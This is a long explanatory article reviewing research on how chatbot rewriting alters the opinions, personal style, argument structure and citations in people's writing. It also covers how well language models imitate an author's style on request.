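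The comparison is also not randomised, because the researchers assigned access to the chatbot at random but participants decided how heavily to use it. Somebody without a firm opinion about money may be more willing to let a chatbot write the essay and also more likely to submit a neutral one. Only the comparison between all 55 people with access and the 45 without is randomised. If light users wrote neutral essays as often as the control group did, the increase across all 55 would be about 34%, or half the headline figure.

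Abdulhai and colleagues take the result to mean that the essays fail to convey what the users thought. But the questionnaire participants filled in beforehand covered their writing habits and attitudes to AI, not their views on money, so there is no record of their opinions to compare the essays with. In one of the printed conversations, the neutrality clearly came from the participant, who asked for an introduction arguing that people need some money but that money alone can't bring true happiness. The student essays on self-driving cars are better evidence that models soften opinions, because the first drafts record what the writers thought.

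Heavy users also felt that their essays were less in their own voice, a large difference (*p* < 0.001). They rated the essays as less creative too, but the evidence for that is weak, with *p* = 0.0385 on one of at least five questions. They were about as satisfied with their essays as the control group and found them about as hard to write. *How LLMs Distort & Transform Our Language*, an earlier version of the paper with 50 participants, reports the same loss of voice and creativity.

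The loss of voice is unsurprising in people who let a chatbot generate much of their text, but their satisfaction was unchanged. Asking users whether they like the result therefore won't reveal whether it still sounds like them. A developer who trains a model on such ratings would have little reason to notice the problem.

Heavy users' essays also relied more on statistics and expert opinion, while people writing alone drew more on personal experience. The extra evidence isn't necessarily accurate. One participant asked the chatbot for an opening "with an objective point of view", without mentioning sources. It responded with a paragraph citing a 2010 study by Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton for the claim that income above about $75,000 a year does not significantly increase life satisfaction. The study, "High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being", is real, but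 it found a plateau only in people's day-to-day emotions. Their evaluation of their lives kept rising with income. The finished essay therefore cites a study that doesn't support its claim.

### Why CLEAR reached a different conclusion

Huber and Niklaus used the same student essays and concluded that "semantically the texts do not change". Some of their disagreement with Abdulhai and colleagues may come from the models and the prompts. Huber and Niklaus's detailed results are for Llama, an open model from 2024, and their main prompt included three examples of sentences that human writers had changed, which may have encouraged the model to stay close to the draft. Abdulhai and colleagues gave no such examples. Llama cut the first drafts by a quarter, while the three printed general revisions by gpt-5-mini are all longer than the drafts and contain new points.

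The measures differ even more. In CLEAR, the semantic level consists of scores for sentiment, general text quality and the shape of the rhetorical tree. None of these compares the claims in a draft with those in its rewrite, and the tree became considerably shallower. The conclusion that meaning stayed the same seems to rest on the manual reading and on the small number of sentences that Llama added or deleted. But CLEAR's alignment counts a rephrased sentence as a copy. It would probably match the student's statement that self-driving cars will be a hindrance with the model's statement that they are likely to be one in the near term, and record no change. The embeddings, by contrast, may register a change of tone as a change of meaning.

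The results on tone are easier to reconcile. Huber and Niklaus gave each text a single score from negative to positive, and the average score barely changed. If positive and negative words both became more common, as they did in the newer study, they would partly cancel out in that score.

The two sets of figures mostly agree on implicit style. Llama used longer words and more noun phrases, and the newer models used more nouns and adjectives and fewer pronouns. The figures for coordinating conjunctions such as "and" seem to conflict, because these words became 13% to 90% more common with the newer models, while Llama joined far fewer clauses with them. But Llama also joined more noun phrases, as in "safety, productivity and mobility". The newer models may have done the same, which would raise the number of conjunctions even if those models joined fewer clauses. The copying that Huber and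 Niklaus report probably concerned visible conventions, so it doesn't conflict with these figures.

A much larger study, *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025), supports part of each conclusion. It found that models kept the core content of the texts they polished but reduced the variation in writing complexity by 21% to 50%. A model can keep the core content and still change the conclusion. The grammar edit of the sceptical essay still discusses hackers, costs and disabled passengers, so a summary of its main points would look much like a summary of the draft. But the edit differs from the draft in how firmly it opposes self-driving cars and in what it recommends.

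### Sources in the printed revisions

Abdulhai and colleagues did not count references, so their study neither confirms nor refutes the report that Llama invented them. They print fifteen revisions by gpt-5-mini, five for each of three essays, and none of them adds a source. Fifteen revisions are too few to show that newer models no longer invent references, particularly as only two of the three drafts name a source.

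The revisions change how the essays use their existing evidence. One draft states, without naming a source, that human error causes 81% of crashes. The general revision attributes a similar figure to unnamed "studies". Another draft cites the US Centers for Disease Control for the number of road deaths, then says in the student's own voice that distracted driving is the main cause. The general revision puts both points after a single "according to", so the agency appears to be the source of both. If the agency never made the claim about distraction, the model has turned a correct citation into an unsupported one without adding a reference. The expanded version of the same essay no longer mentions the agency.

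## What rewriting removes from an author's style

The student essays show what a model changes in one writer's text, but testing whether it also makes different writers sound alike requires texts by many people. Sourati and colleagues analysed more than 880,000 texts in a study released as a preprint in 2025 and published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026. They tracked Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts month by month, and had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite thousands of other texts.

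The monthly records show writing becoming more uniform after the launch of ChatGPT, but they are weak evidence about the cause. The abstracts had been growing more alike since at least 2018, and in local news the share of articles flagged as AI-generated didn't predict the decline in variety. The rewriting experiment isolates the effect of the models.

### Less variation between authors

For the experiment, Sourati and colleagues used 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. Their prompts did not specify a style. One was "Rephrase the following text", and another asked for the best syntax and grammar and any other necessary revisions.

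They gave each text a complexity score, the average of five measures. Four concern vocabulary, such as the number of different words divided by the total number of words. The fifth is the average distance between grammatically linked words. They then calculated how widely the scores varied across texts:

$$\sigma^2=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-\bar c)^2$$

Here *c*ᵢ is the score of text *i*, *c̄* is the average score and *N* is the number of texts. If three essays score 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and their rewrites score 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the average stays at 0.6 but the variance falls by 75%, from about 0.027 to 0.007.

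Sourati and colleagues report a 21% to 50% reduction in this variance. They used Levene's test to check whether the drop was larger than chance would explain, and it was in ten of the twelve main combinations of model, request and type of text. The largest drop came when Llama 3 rephrased Reddit stories. When the same model corrected the grammar of abstracts, the variance rose by 23%, though this could be due to chance.

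Because variance is a squared quantity, the drop in variance makes the change look bigger than it is. The typical distance from the average shrank by only 11% to 29%. Some of that may come from length, because longer texts repeat more words. If a model makes long and short texts more similar in length, their vocabulary scores also move closer together.

The effect was also less consistent for students. The supplement covers 2,348 essays in which psychology students wrote down their thoughts as they came. GPT-3.5 left the variance of these essays unchanged when asked to rephrase them or correct their grammar, and only five of the twelve requests it was given reduced the variance significantly. Gemini Pro reduced it by 26% and 41% with the two main requests. These essays don't argue for anything, so the results may differ for argumentative essays.

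Much stronger models have since replaced all three. The size of the effect may have changed, but its direction probably hasn't, since the newer models that Abdulhai and colleagues tested also shifted the vocabulary of different student essays in the same direction.

### Why similarity scores stayed high

The rewrites scored high on similarity of meaning. Sourati and colleagues computed an embedding of each draft and each rewrite with OpenAI's *text-embedding-ada-002*, which the company now labels an older model. They then took the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings:

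$$\cos(\mathbf a,\mathbf b)=\frac{\mathbf a\cdot\mathbf b}{\lVert\mathbf a\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf b\rVert}$$

The cosine is 1 when both embeddings point in the same direction. It was above 0.95 for 87% of the pairs, which is the main evidence that the models kept the core content.

Each cosine compares a draft only with its own rewrite, so it does not measure whether the authors' styles have become more alike. In the example with three essays, no score moved by more than 0.1, but the two outer essays moved towards each other and most of the variance disappeared. Embeddings also depend heavily on topic, which stays the same when a model removes every "I" and "you" from an essay on self-driving cars.

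A cosine of 0.95 doesn't mean that 95% of the meaning survived. In *Why cosine_similarity between embedding vectors is always above .68*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user reports that ada-002 gave a cosine of 0.70 to a pair of sentences, one about a recession and the other about tulips. If that is typical, ada-002's usable scale starts at around 0.7, not 0. Other embedding models have different scales. In *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, Tacheny (2026) found that sentence pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human similarity rating of 0.76 with one model and 0.19 with another.

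A high cosine similarity can't rule out a reversed conclusion either. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase and with its negation. Eight of nine embedding models gave the negation a higher similarity score than the paraphrase, and the ninth scored them equally. Even among the sentence pairs that people had rated most alike, the negation scored higher than the paraphrase about 23% of the time.

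According to *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025), opposites get similar embeddings because embedding models learn what a word means from the words around it, and opposites tend to appear among similar words.

Changes that soften a claim are also hard to detect. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a similarity check used in a working software system to catch rewritten instructions whose meaning had changed. The check missed all 56 altered instructions, including one that changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" and received a similarity score of 0.96. Its scores were least useful for changes such as "must" to "should", which resemble the softened claims in the student essays. Some stronger embedding models were much better at distinguishing reversals from paraphrases when both shared the same number of words with the original.

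These experiments didn't use ada-002, so they can't show how many rewrites changed the meaning of the original. Four members of Sourati and colleagues' team did compare 20 Reddit texts with their rewrites, and the average rating was 2.97 out of 3. But those texts were fiction, which rarely has a conclusion that a rewrite could reverse.

### Guessing who wrote a text

Sourati and colleagues also tested whether software could still infer an author's traits after a rewrite. They used speeches by members of Congress, whose age, gender and party are public, and texts by people who had filled in questionnaires on personality, empathy or moral values. They trained classifiers on the original texts and tested them on the rewrites. The table gives the average F1 score, which combines the share of a group's members that a classifier finds with how often its labels are right, and has a maximum of 1.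 The last column, calculated from the others, gives the share of the classifiers' lead over random guessing that was lost after rewriting.

| Trait | Originals | Rewrites | Random guessing | Lead lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 | 85% |
| Moral values | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.521 | 52% |
| Empathy | 0.657 | 0.603 | 0.541 | 47% |
| Party | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 | 42% |
| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 | 39% |
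| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 | 36% |

Sourati and colleagues summarise this as a fall of six percentage points. The classifiers weren't much better than guessing to begin with, so the fall removed between a third and most of their advantage.

After the texts were rewritten, the classifiers more often misjudged their authors as older, male, Democratic or less empathetic. The models had cut pronouns, swear words and conversational words such as "yeah", which may make an author seem older.

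Rewriting weakened some links between words and traits. In the original speeches, women used more negative emotion words than men, and rewriting shrank the gap from 0.25 to 0.09 standard deviations. Other reported losses are doubtful. Sourati and colleagues count the link between extraversion and pronouns among those that rewriting erased, but the correlation was already tiny and only fell from 0.064 to 0.055, although it was no longer statistically significant.

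### Can a reader learn to read polished text?

The classifiers saw no rewritten texts during training, so their errors have two possible explanations: rewriting may have removed the information they relied on, or it may have only changed how that information is expressed. For example, if a model replaces every "furious" with "disappointed" and every "annoyed" with "concerned", a classifier trained on the originals would struggle, but a reader with enough experience of rewrites could still work out who was furious. If the model replaces both words with "concerned", no reader could tell from the rewrite which one the author had used.

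Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, separated these cases by retraining the reader on polished text. They treat polishing as a channel, like a telephone line, between a sender and a reader. Their 33,841 texts were mostly short messages such as tweets and online comments, which people had already rated for qualities such as toxicity and politeness. The main request was "Please polish this message before I send it. Keep its meaning." A classifier then estimated each quality from the original and from the polished version. For most qualities, they measured how much got through as

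$$\text{retention}=\frac{\operatorname{corr}(\rho(\Pi(m)),\,s)}{\operatorname{corr}(\rho(m),\,s)}$$

where *m* is the message, Π(*m*) its polished version, *s* the human rating of the original and ρ the classifier's estimate. Retention is 100% if the classifier ranks the polished messages as accurately as the originals.

One pair of comments had human toxicity ratings of 0.17 and 0.89, and a classifier estimated 0.33 and 0.93 from the original text. Llama-3.1-8B then polished both comments, changing "some drunk moron will start another one soon" to "it's only a matter of time before another incident occurs". The classifier's estimates fell to 0.04 and 0.01, making the estimate for the more hostile comment slightly lower than the one for the milder comment.

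Across all the comments that Llama polished, the correlation between the classifier's scores and human toxicity ratings fell from 0.830 to 0.345. Retraining the classifier on polished comments raised the correlation to 0.533, recovering 39% of the loss. Chen and Chen interpret the remaining 61% as information that polishing destroyed. A more capable reader might recover some of it, but when they told a language model about the polishing, it recovered only 6% of its own loss.

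How much of an author's style rewriting removed depended on the model, the request and the stylistic quality being considered. In the table, back-translation means translating a message into German and back, which rewords it without trying to improve it.

| Model and request | Words or word parts changed | Toxicity kept | Politeness kept | Irony kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, grammar only | 3% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
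| Qwen3-14B, polish | 10% | 94% | 97% | 101% |
| Qwen3-14B, more professional | 29% | 60% | 81% | 102% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, grammar only | 6% | 98% | 99% | 101% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, polish | 36% | 42% | 67% | 101% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, more professional | 63% | 28% | 42% | 88% |
| Back-translation | 21% | 92% | 89% | 97% |

The more a model rewrote, the more hostility and rudeness it removed, though it mostly kept the irony. Rewording alone doesn't explain the loss, because back-translation changed a fifth of the text and kept nearly all of these qualities. Llama removed profanity from 82% of the messages that contained it and removed repeated punctuation from 84%. Readers use both features to recognise hostility. Asking Llama to keep the writer's exact tone raised the retention of toxicity to only 64%.

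The readers in this experiment were all software, and the models were small open ones. Hostility also belongs more to a message than to an author's style, and many people ask for polishing precisely to remove it. The method, however, carries over to essays. It shows that polishing really removes at least some of what a classifier then misses, which Sourati and colleagues couldn't establish.

### Traces of a native language

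People who learned English as a second language often keep habits from their first language. Japanese, Chinese and Korean have no articles, for example, and their speakers tend to use "a" and "the" less. In *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, Utami and Sasano (2026) tested whether these habits still show in published research. They trained two language models to sort abstracts into eight groups: American English, British English, French, German, Italian, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. They then tested the models on 1,200 abstracts from three periods.

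The better classifier scored 0.726 on abstracts from 2015 or earlier, 0.637 on those from 2016 to 2022 and 0.620 on those from 2023 to 2025. Most of the decline came before ChatGPT was in wide use, and the later drop is small enough to be due to chance. Utami and Sasano suggest that machine translation, which improved greatly around 2016, had already begun to make academic English more uniform.

Utami and Sasano also had GPT-4o, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B rewrite the abstracts using three prompts, which ranged from proofreading to a rewrite fit for a high-quality publication. GPT-4o reduced the score on the oldest abstracts from 0.726 to 0.462, a larger drop than the whole decline between periods. Random guessing would score about 0.125. They call the result an upper bound because few researchers give a model an entire abstract to rewrite.

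The classifier labelled 56% of the oldest abstracts by British authors as British before GPT-4o rewrote them, and 11% afterwards. Utami and Sasano point to a drift towards American English, and the classifier did apply the American label about twice as often after rewriting. But their figures imply that it also applied the Korean label nearly twice as often, and GPT-4o is unlikely to have made the abstracts more Korean. The classifier probably also made errors because the rewritten text was unfamiliar. Retraining it on rewrites, as Chen and Chen did with theirs, would show how much of the drop reflects a loss of British style.

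The native-language labels are also uncertain, because Utami and Sasano inferred them from authors' names and affiliations. A researcher with a Chinese name who grew up in the United States could be in the wrong group.

### Benefits for the author

Some of the variation that rewriting removes isn't worth keeping. Measures of vocabulary count a misspelling as a new word, so correcting it can make two essays more alike without changing either author's style. Removing clutter can also make a writer easier to understand. But polishing doesn't reliably remove only this kind of variation. Chen and Chen split the variation in their toxicity estimates into a part that matched human ratings and a part that didn't. Llama removed 95% of the part that matched and only 11% of the part that didn't.

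The case for privacy is stronger. A job applicant may not want an employer to use software to guess their age or politics from a cover letter. Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that weaker cues could reduce surveillance and discrimination, but they didn't test whether anyone was treated better. The protection is only partial, since their classifiers still predicted every trait better than chance. Rewriting could also expose an applicant to age discrimination by making their letter look like the work of someone older.

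Second-language writers may have the most to gain from rewriting. Correct English takes them more effort than it takes native speakers, and a reviewer who judges papers by their English could treat them more fairly if their phrasing no longer stood out. Proofreading alone might be enough to hide a writer's first language, but Utami and Sasano averaged the results of their three requests, so their scores don't show whether it is.

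## How well models imitate an author on request

Few of the requests in these experiments asked the model to keep the author's style, and models might keep more of it when asked. Researchers have tested this by giving models samples of a person's writing and telling them to imitate it. The results depend on the model's tendency to repeat patterns in its input and on the default style that instruction tuning adds, and these two influences often conflict.

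### How a phrase in the draft reaches the rewrite

Current chatbots run on transformers, a type of language model with components called attention heads. An attention head assigns weights to the earlier tokens in a text and uses information from the heavily weighted ones to help predict the next token. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how two of these heads can together copy a sequence. Suppose a draft contains the phrase "a coat you only buy after it rains", each word is one token, and the model has just generated "coat" in its rewrite. The two heads can then make "you" more likely to come next.

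1. While the model processed the draft, a head in an early layer added to each token a record of the token before it. The word "you" therefore carries the record "comes after *coat*".
2. A head in a later layer, the induction head, compares the latest token of the rewrite with these records. "Coat" matches the record on "you", so "you" gets a large weight.
3. The induction head raises the probability that the next token is "you".

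The same steps then make "only" more likely after "you", and so on to the end of the phrase. They work even for random tokens, so the model can copy uncommon phrases too. But they only continue a phrase that the rewrite has already begun. If the model replaces "coat" with "matter of experience", it has no match in the draft to continue, and the rest of the image probably disappears too.

When Olsson and colleagues switched off the induction heads in small models, the models became much worse at using earlier text to predict later text. Their evidence for large models was mainly correlational. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, describes the mechanism in larger models as more complex but based on the same principle.

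Models can also copy meaning without copying the wording. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a second set of heads, separate from those that copy single tokens, that copy whole words or names as units of meaning. Switching these off damaged translation but not verbatim copying. Switching off 32 of the single-token heads instead made Llama 2 7B paraphrase a literary sentence it was prompted to repeat. The model dropped "not without pleasure" and changed "in many cases" to "many times", but still compared a poet to a fiery orb. A student's essay changes in a similar way when a chatbot rewrites it. But Feucht and colleagues didn't test requests to improve a text, so it is unknown whether a chatbot relies more on the second set of heads when it polishes an essay.

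### What instruction tuning adds

Instruction tuning can outweigh this copying without disabling it. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the ideal result of a common form of reinforcement learning:

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Here *x* is the input, *y* a possible response and *r* its reward, or grade. The base model's probability is π_base, and β sets how strongly the grades count. Suppose the base model keeps the coat in 60% of its rewrites, but rewrites without it score two points higher. The share without the coat then rises from 40% to 83% with β = 1, and to 97% with β = 2. The draft still affects the result through π_base, but a modest preference among graders can outweigh it.

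In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) gave six models about 500 words from each of thousands of texts, including academic articles, news, fiction and film scripts. They had each model write 500 more words in the same style, tone and diction, then compared the style of the output with that of the author's actual next 500 words. The models included two sizes of Llama 3, each as a base model and as an instruction-tuned one.

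The instruction-tuned models used present participial clauses, such as "leaning on his agility", two to five times as often as people did. They used nominalisations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "destruction") up to about twice as often. The base models stayed much closer to human rates. The word "tapestry" appeared in 23% of GPT-4o's texts, about 155 times the human rate. Larger models were no closer to human style than smaller ones.

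All six models received a sample of the author's writing, so a lack of information can't explain why the tuned versions of Llama did worse than the base versions. The task favoured base models because pre-training teaches models to continue a text. However, base models sometimes get stuck repeating themselves, and one text by the smaller base model contains the name "Deborah" 308 times.

*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) compared a base version of GPT-3.5 with its instruction-tuned version and found that instruction tuning changed the style mostly in fiction, while journalism and academic prose stayed relatively stable. Argumentative essays are closer to academic prose than to fiction, so an average across many genres could overstate how much their style changes.

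Instruction tuning weakens some kinds of copying but not others. In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) had 16 models continue human conversations. The instruction-tuned models generally matched the previous speaker's style less closely than the base models did, but repeated more of the speaker's proper nouns. In *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, Eberstadt (2026) found that tuning increased grammatical overlap with the previous turn in all eight pairs of models tested. Some of that overlap may come from constructions that tuned models use regardless of what the other speaker said.

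A stronger default may also make a model worse at following a request for something else. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) found that instruction-tuned models were worse than base models at tasks that depend heavily on adapting to examples in the input. Dierking and colleagues trained models to favour one value over another, such as individualism over collectivism. With more training, the models increasingly chose the favoured side even when told to take the other. In most failures, the model could no longer identify which answer matched the instruction, and further training on that skill alone restored much of the lost ability. Their experiments concern values, but if style works the same way, telling a chatbot to "keep my voice" might fail because the model can't identify which version sounds like the author.

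### Imitating ordinary writers from a few samples

Famous authors are poor subjects for a test of imitation, because a model may have been trained on their work. *Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) instead used 400 ordinary writers of news articles, emails, forum posts and blogs. For each test, one model summarised a real text. Another model received the summary and five other texts by the same author, and had to write a text that matched the summary in that author's style. In a control condition, four of the six models tested received only the summary.

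The researchers used four measures. One classifier ranked the authors most likely to have written each output, and another predicted whether the output and the original text had the same author. A statistical profile covered each author's habits of vocabulary and grammar, and the commercial detector GPTZero estimated whether a person had written the text. The table gives results on two of these measures for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

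| Genre | Correct author in top five, no samples | With five samples | Real texts | GPTZero says human, no samples | With five samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 88% | 92% | 95% | 0.4% | 20% |
| Email | 29% | 60% | 80% | 2% | 54% |
| Forum posts | 19% | 36% | 90% | 1% | 21% |
| Blogs | 20% | 44% | 96% | 1% | 19% |

Wang, Tripto and colleagues conclude that models approximate personal style in structured genres like news and email but struggle with forums and blogs. The scores for news are weak evidence of imitation, however, because the classifier named the right journalist among its top five guesses 88% of the time even when the model had never seen that journalist's writing. Each journalist covered different topics, so the topic of the summary was enough to identify the author.

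The improvement from adding samples is a better guide. Five samples closed 60% of the gap between the control condition and the writers' real texts for email, about a third for blogs and a quarter for forum posts. The samples helped, but the model still missed most of what identifies an informal writer.

Increasing the number of writing samples from two to ten barely improved the scores, which suggests that the model already had enough evidence about the author. Choosing samples on the same topic as the new text made the results worse. For email, averaged over three models, the share of texts with the correct author in the top five fell from 69% to 36%. Wang, Tripto and colleagues suspect that samples on one topic show too little of an author's range.

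They also tried adding the opening of the real text, up to 50 words. GPTZero then classed more of the continuations as human, but the classifiers did not consistently link them to the right author. This condition is the most like rewriting, though in a real rewrite the model has far more of the author's writing to work from, because it is given the whole draft. Studies of rewriting, such as that of Sourati and colleagues, show that models often fail to preserve the author's style even with the whole draft.

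### Newer models and copied sentences

Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, tested newer models in December 2025 and January 2026. Each model received about 2,100 words of Amazon reviews, three reviews by the same person, and had to write a review of a different kind of product in that person's style. A simple prompt asked for little more than that, while a detailed prompt named features to imitate, such as sentence rhythm and vocabulary, and forbade copying sentences or phrases.

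Gupta and Ishihara measured style with embeddings from a program trained to place texts by the same author close together. The distance between two texts is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings. Across the whole collection, this distance averaged 0.20 between reviews by the same person and 0.37 between reviews by different people. They counted an imitation as successful if the distance was below 0.265, the value that best separated same-author pairs from different-author pairs. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for the simple prompt and the second for the detailed one.

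| Model | Average distance from the author | Successful imitations | Sentences copied exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.31 / 0.30 | 29% / 36% | 743 / 690 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.38 / 0.37 | 2% / 3% | 11 / 17 |
| GPT 5.2 | 0.45 / 0.45 | 0% / 0% | 2 / 3 |
| GPT 5.2 Pro | 0.47 / 0.45 | 0% / 0% | 13 / 1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0% / 0% | 34 / 47 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.45 / 0.53 | 3% / 0% | 38 / 2 |

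Claude's reviews were about as far from the target author as a stranger's would be, and those by the GPT models, DeepSeek and Grok were even further away. The models seem to have written mostly in their own default styles, whereas another Amazon reviewer would at least write like a customer. Gupta and Ishihara could also tell the six models and the human reviewers apart about 87% of the time from word frequencies alone.

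Gemini did much better, but partly by copying. It reproduced between three and four sentences per review word for word, and explicitly banning copying made little difference. One customer's sentence began with a capitalised "WHY" and asked why a certain brand hadn't come to mind before they bought "the Proctor-Silex". Gemini kept the capitals, the customer's double dash and almost all of the wording, but replaced "the Proctor-Silex" with "the off-brand torture device".

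People also repeat themselves. Gupta and Ishihara compared three reviews by each of 100 customers with three others by the same customer and found 58 exact matches in total. Reusing a favourite phrase is part of a person's style, so a ban on copying could make an imitation worse. But Gemini copied far more than the customers repeated themselves, so we can't use its success rate to judge how well it learned anyone's style.

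The models imitated a customer's style more closely when that customer's own reviews were more alike, with a rank correlation of 0.66 for Gemini and 0.51 for Claude (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The link was statistically significant for every model except DeepSeek. Unusual styles were not reliably harder or easier to imitate. Gupta and Ishihara chose the 100 most consistent of 2,144 reviewers, so a typical reviewer would probably be even harder to imitate.

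### Copying what is visible and losing the rest

Gemini's reviews are the best available evidence that a model can copy visible features of a text and still miss its implicit style. Gemini copied at least one sentence exactly or almost exactly from most authors, yet about two-thirds of its reviews were too far from the author's style to count as successful. At least some of its imitations of authors whose catchphrases and capitals it borrowed must therefore have failed.

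Blevins and colleagues found a similar split in conversations. Instruction-tuned models repeated more names than base models but usually matched the speaker's use of function words, such as articles, pronouns and conjunctions, less closely. Readers notice names more easily than they notice how often someone uses "the". This evidence is less direct, though, because names belong more to the content of a conversation than to its style.

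For rewritten essays, the split is still an inference, because Huber and Niklaus didn't count the peculiarities that Llama copied. In *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) write that prompting a model to imitate an author tends to capture surface markers rather than implicit habits, but they state this as background and don't test it there. Their method trains extra weights on an author's texts while suppressing signals about what the texts discuss, and they report closer imitations than with earlier methods. Training these weights requires more writing and more technical skill than most students have.

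Rewriting can also change a text's visible conventions, by removing citations as well as adding them. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found that models often removed references when asked to improve scientific texts, and that the improved texts contained fewer brackets.

### Editing a model's draft by hand

A writer could also let the model produce the text and restore the style afterwards. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* with 81 people, using tasks where personal style matters, such as wedding vows and apology letters. Each person completed two tasks alone. For four other tasks, they listed the details to include, then edited a draft that OpenAI's o4-mini wrote from the list.

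The editing made the drafts more like the person's own writing (by 0.55 standard deviations) and less like the model's (by 0.41), measured with the same kind of authorship embedding that Gupta and Ishihara used. But the edited texts were still closer to the model's style than to the person's own, by 1.43 standard deviations. They also resembled other people's edited texts more than the editor's own unassisted writing.

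Participants made some edits to remove well-known signs of AI writing, such as em dashes, and others as a matter of taste, such as replacing "cozy" with "comfortable" or "assistance" with "help". In an example from Baumler and colleagues, the model's condolence letter about a dog had described the dog's happy wiggle, "making each visit feel like a special occasion". The participant ended the sentence after "wiggle" and began a new one with "She made". That edit removed a present participial clause, a construction that Reinhart and colleagues found instruction-tuned models overuse. Few people would know to look for it, and a writer who removes only the em dashes leaves many such habits in place.

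The participants nevertheless rated their edited texts as representing their style as well as the texts they had written alone. They may have missed the remaining traces of the model, or noticed them and not cared. The measurements may also exaggerate the gap. Only two texts represented each person's own style, and they came from different tasks, so an apology might differ from wedding vows for reasons unrelated to the model.

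In the trial by Abdulhai and colleagues, by contrast, heavy users of a chatbot felt that their essays were less in their own voice. Baumler's participants had to spend at least two minutes editing each draft to make it sound like them, which may have given them a stronger sense of ownership. Neither study asked friends or teachers who knew the writers whether the result sounded like them. Of Baumler's 81 participants, 58 said they would prefer to edit a model's draft when style matters, 20 would rather write alone, and three would use the draft as it was.

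## How models arrange an argument and how their edits can be kept small

A writer who restores their own wording in a model's draft may still keep the model's order of points. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared essays by people and by models on the same contested questions to find out whether models have habits in how they arrange an argument as well as in style.

### The order of paragraphs

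Kim and colleagues took their human essays from two publications. Until 2018 the *New York Times* ran a series called Room for Debate, in which several invited writers answered one question, such as whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. The researchers sampled 195 of these debates, containing 1,039 essays with a median length of 352 words. They added 448 replies from 61 forums in the magazine *Boston Review*, with a median length of 1,150 words. They left out questions whose answers change within about a year, because a model trained on later events might answer them differently for that reason alone.

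Five models (GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Minimax) then answered the same questions under three conditions. In the basic condition, the model received only the question. In the diverse condition, it had to write a set of essays that differed as much as possible in claims and the order of those claims. In the guided condition, it received one human writer's main argument, tone and short biography, and had to write from that person's perspective.

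A language model labelled each paragraph of every essay with its role in the argument: thesis, support, counterclaim, rebuttal, concession, reframing, implication, proposal or none of these. In a separate pass, it labelled each paragraph as argumentation, exposition, narration or description. Kim and colleagues then counted which role followed which. For example, if an essay runs thesis, support, support, proposal, one support paragraph is followed by more support and the other by a proposal, so each makes up 50% of what follows support. The table compares the human essays with those from the basic condition.

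| Step out of a support paragraph | *New York Times*, people | *New York Times*, models | *Boston Review*, people | *Boston Review*, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To more support | 50.5% | 36.0% | 54.5% | 29.7% |
| To a proposal | 12.3% | 29.4% | 7.2% | 17.7% |

The models were also more likely to open with their thesis and end with a proposal, while people mixed support, explanation and the occasional story throughout. Asking the models for variety or giving them a particular writer's position barely changed this pattern. For the *New York Times* questions, about 89% of paragraphs in both conditions were argumentation, compared with 71.5% in the human essays.

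Paragraph length may explain some of the gap. If a columnist spreads one reason over three short paragraphs and a model fits it into one, the columnist's essay has two more steps from one supporting paragraph to another, even though both essays make their points in the same order.

The models wrote these essays from scratch, whereas a model rewriting an essay can follow the draft's order. In CLEAR, Llama mostly kept the students' paragraph divisions, though it added headings and merged sentences. The guided condition comes closest to rewriting because the model was told what the writer wanted to argue, but it wasn't shown how the writer had arranged the argument. The study therefore can't show how often rewrites change the order of a draft.

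The models' own essays usually end with a proposal, which suggests that a model may add one when a student's draft ends on a doubt and recommends nothing. In the self-driving-car essays, gpt-5-mini's revisions added plans for gradual adoption that the students hadn't proposed. Labelling the paragraphs of drafts and rewrites in the same way would show whether this is common.

Training may encourage the pattern. Kim and colleagues paired 550 human essays with model essays that made the same main argument, and had six automatic evaluators choose between them. Two were reward models, which grade responses in reinforcement learning. Both favoured the model's essay in 100% of the debates. An evaluator built for creative writing had no clear preference. The essays differed in style and supporting reasons as well as in order, so the results don't show that order affected the evaluators' choices.

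### Edits that a writer can accept one by one

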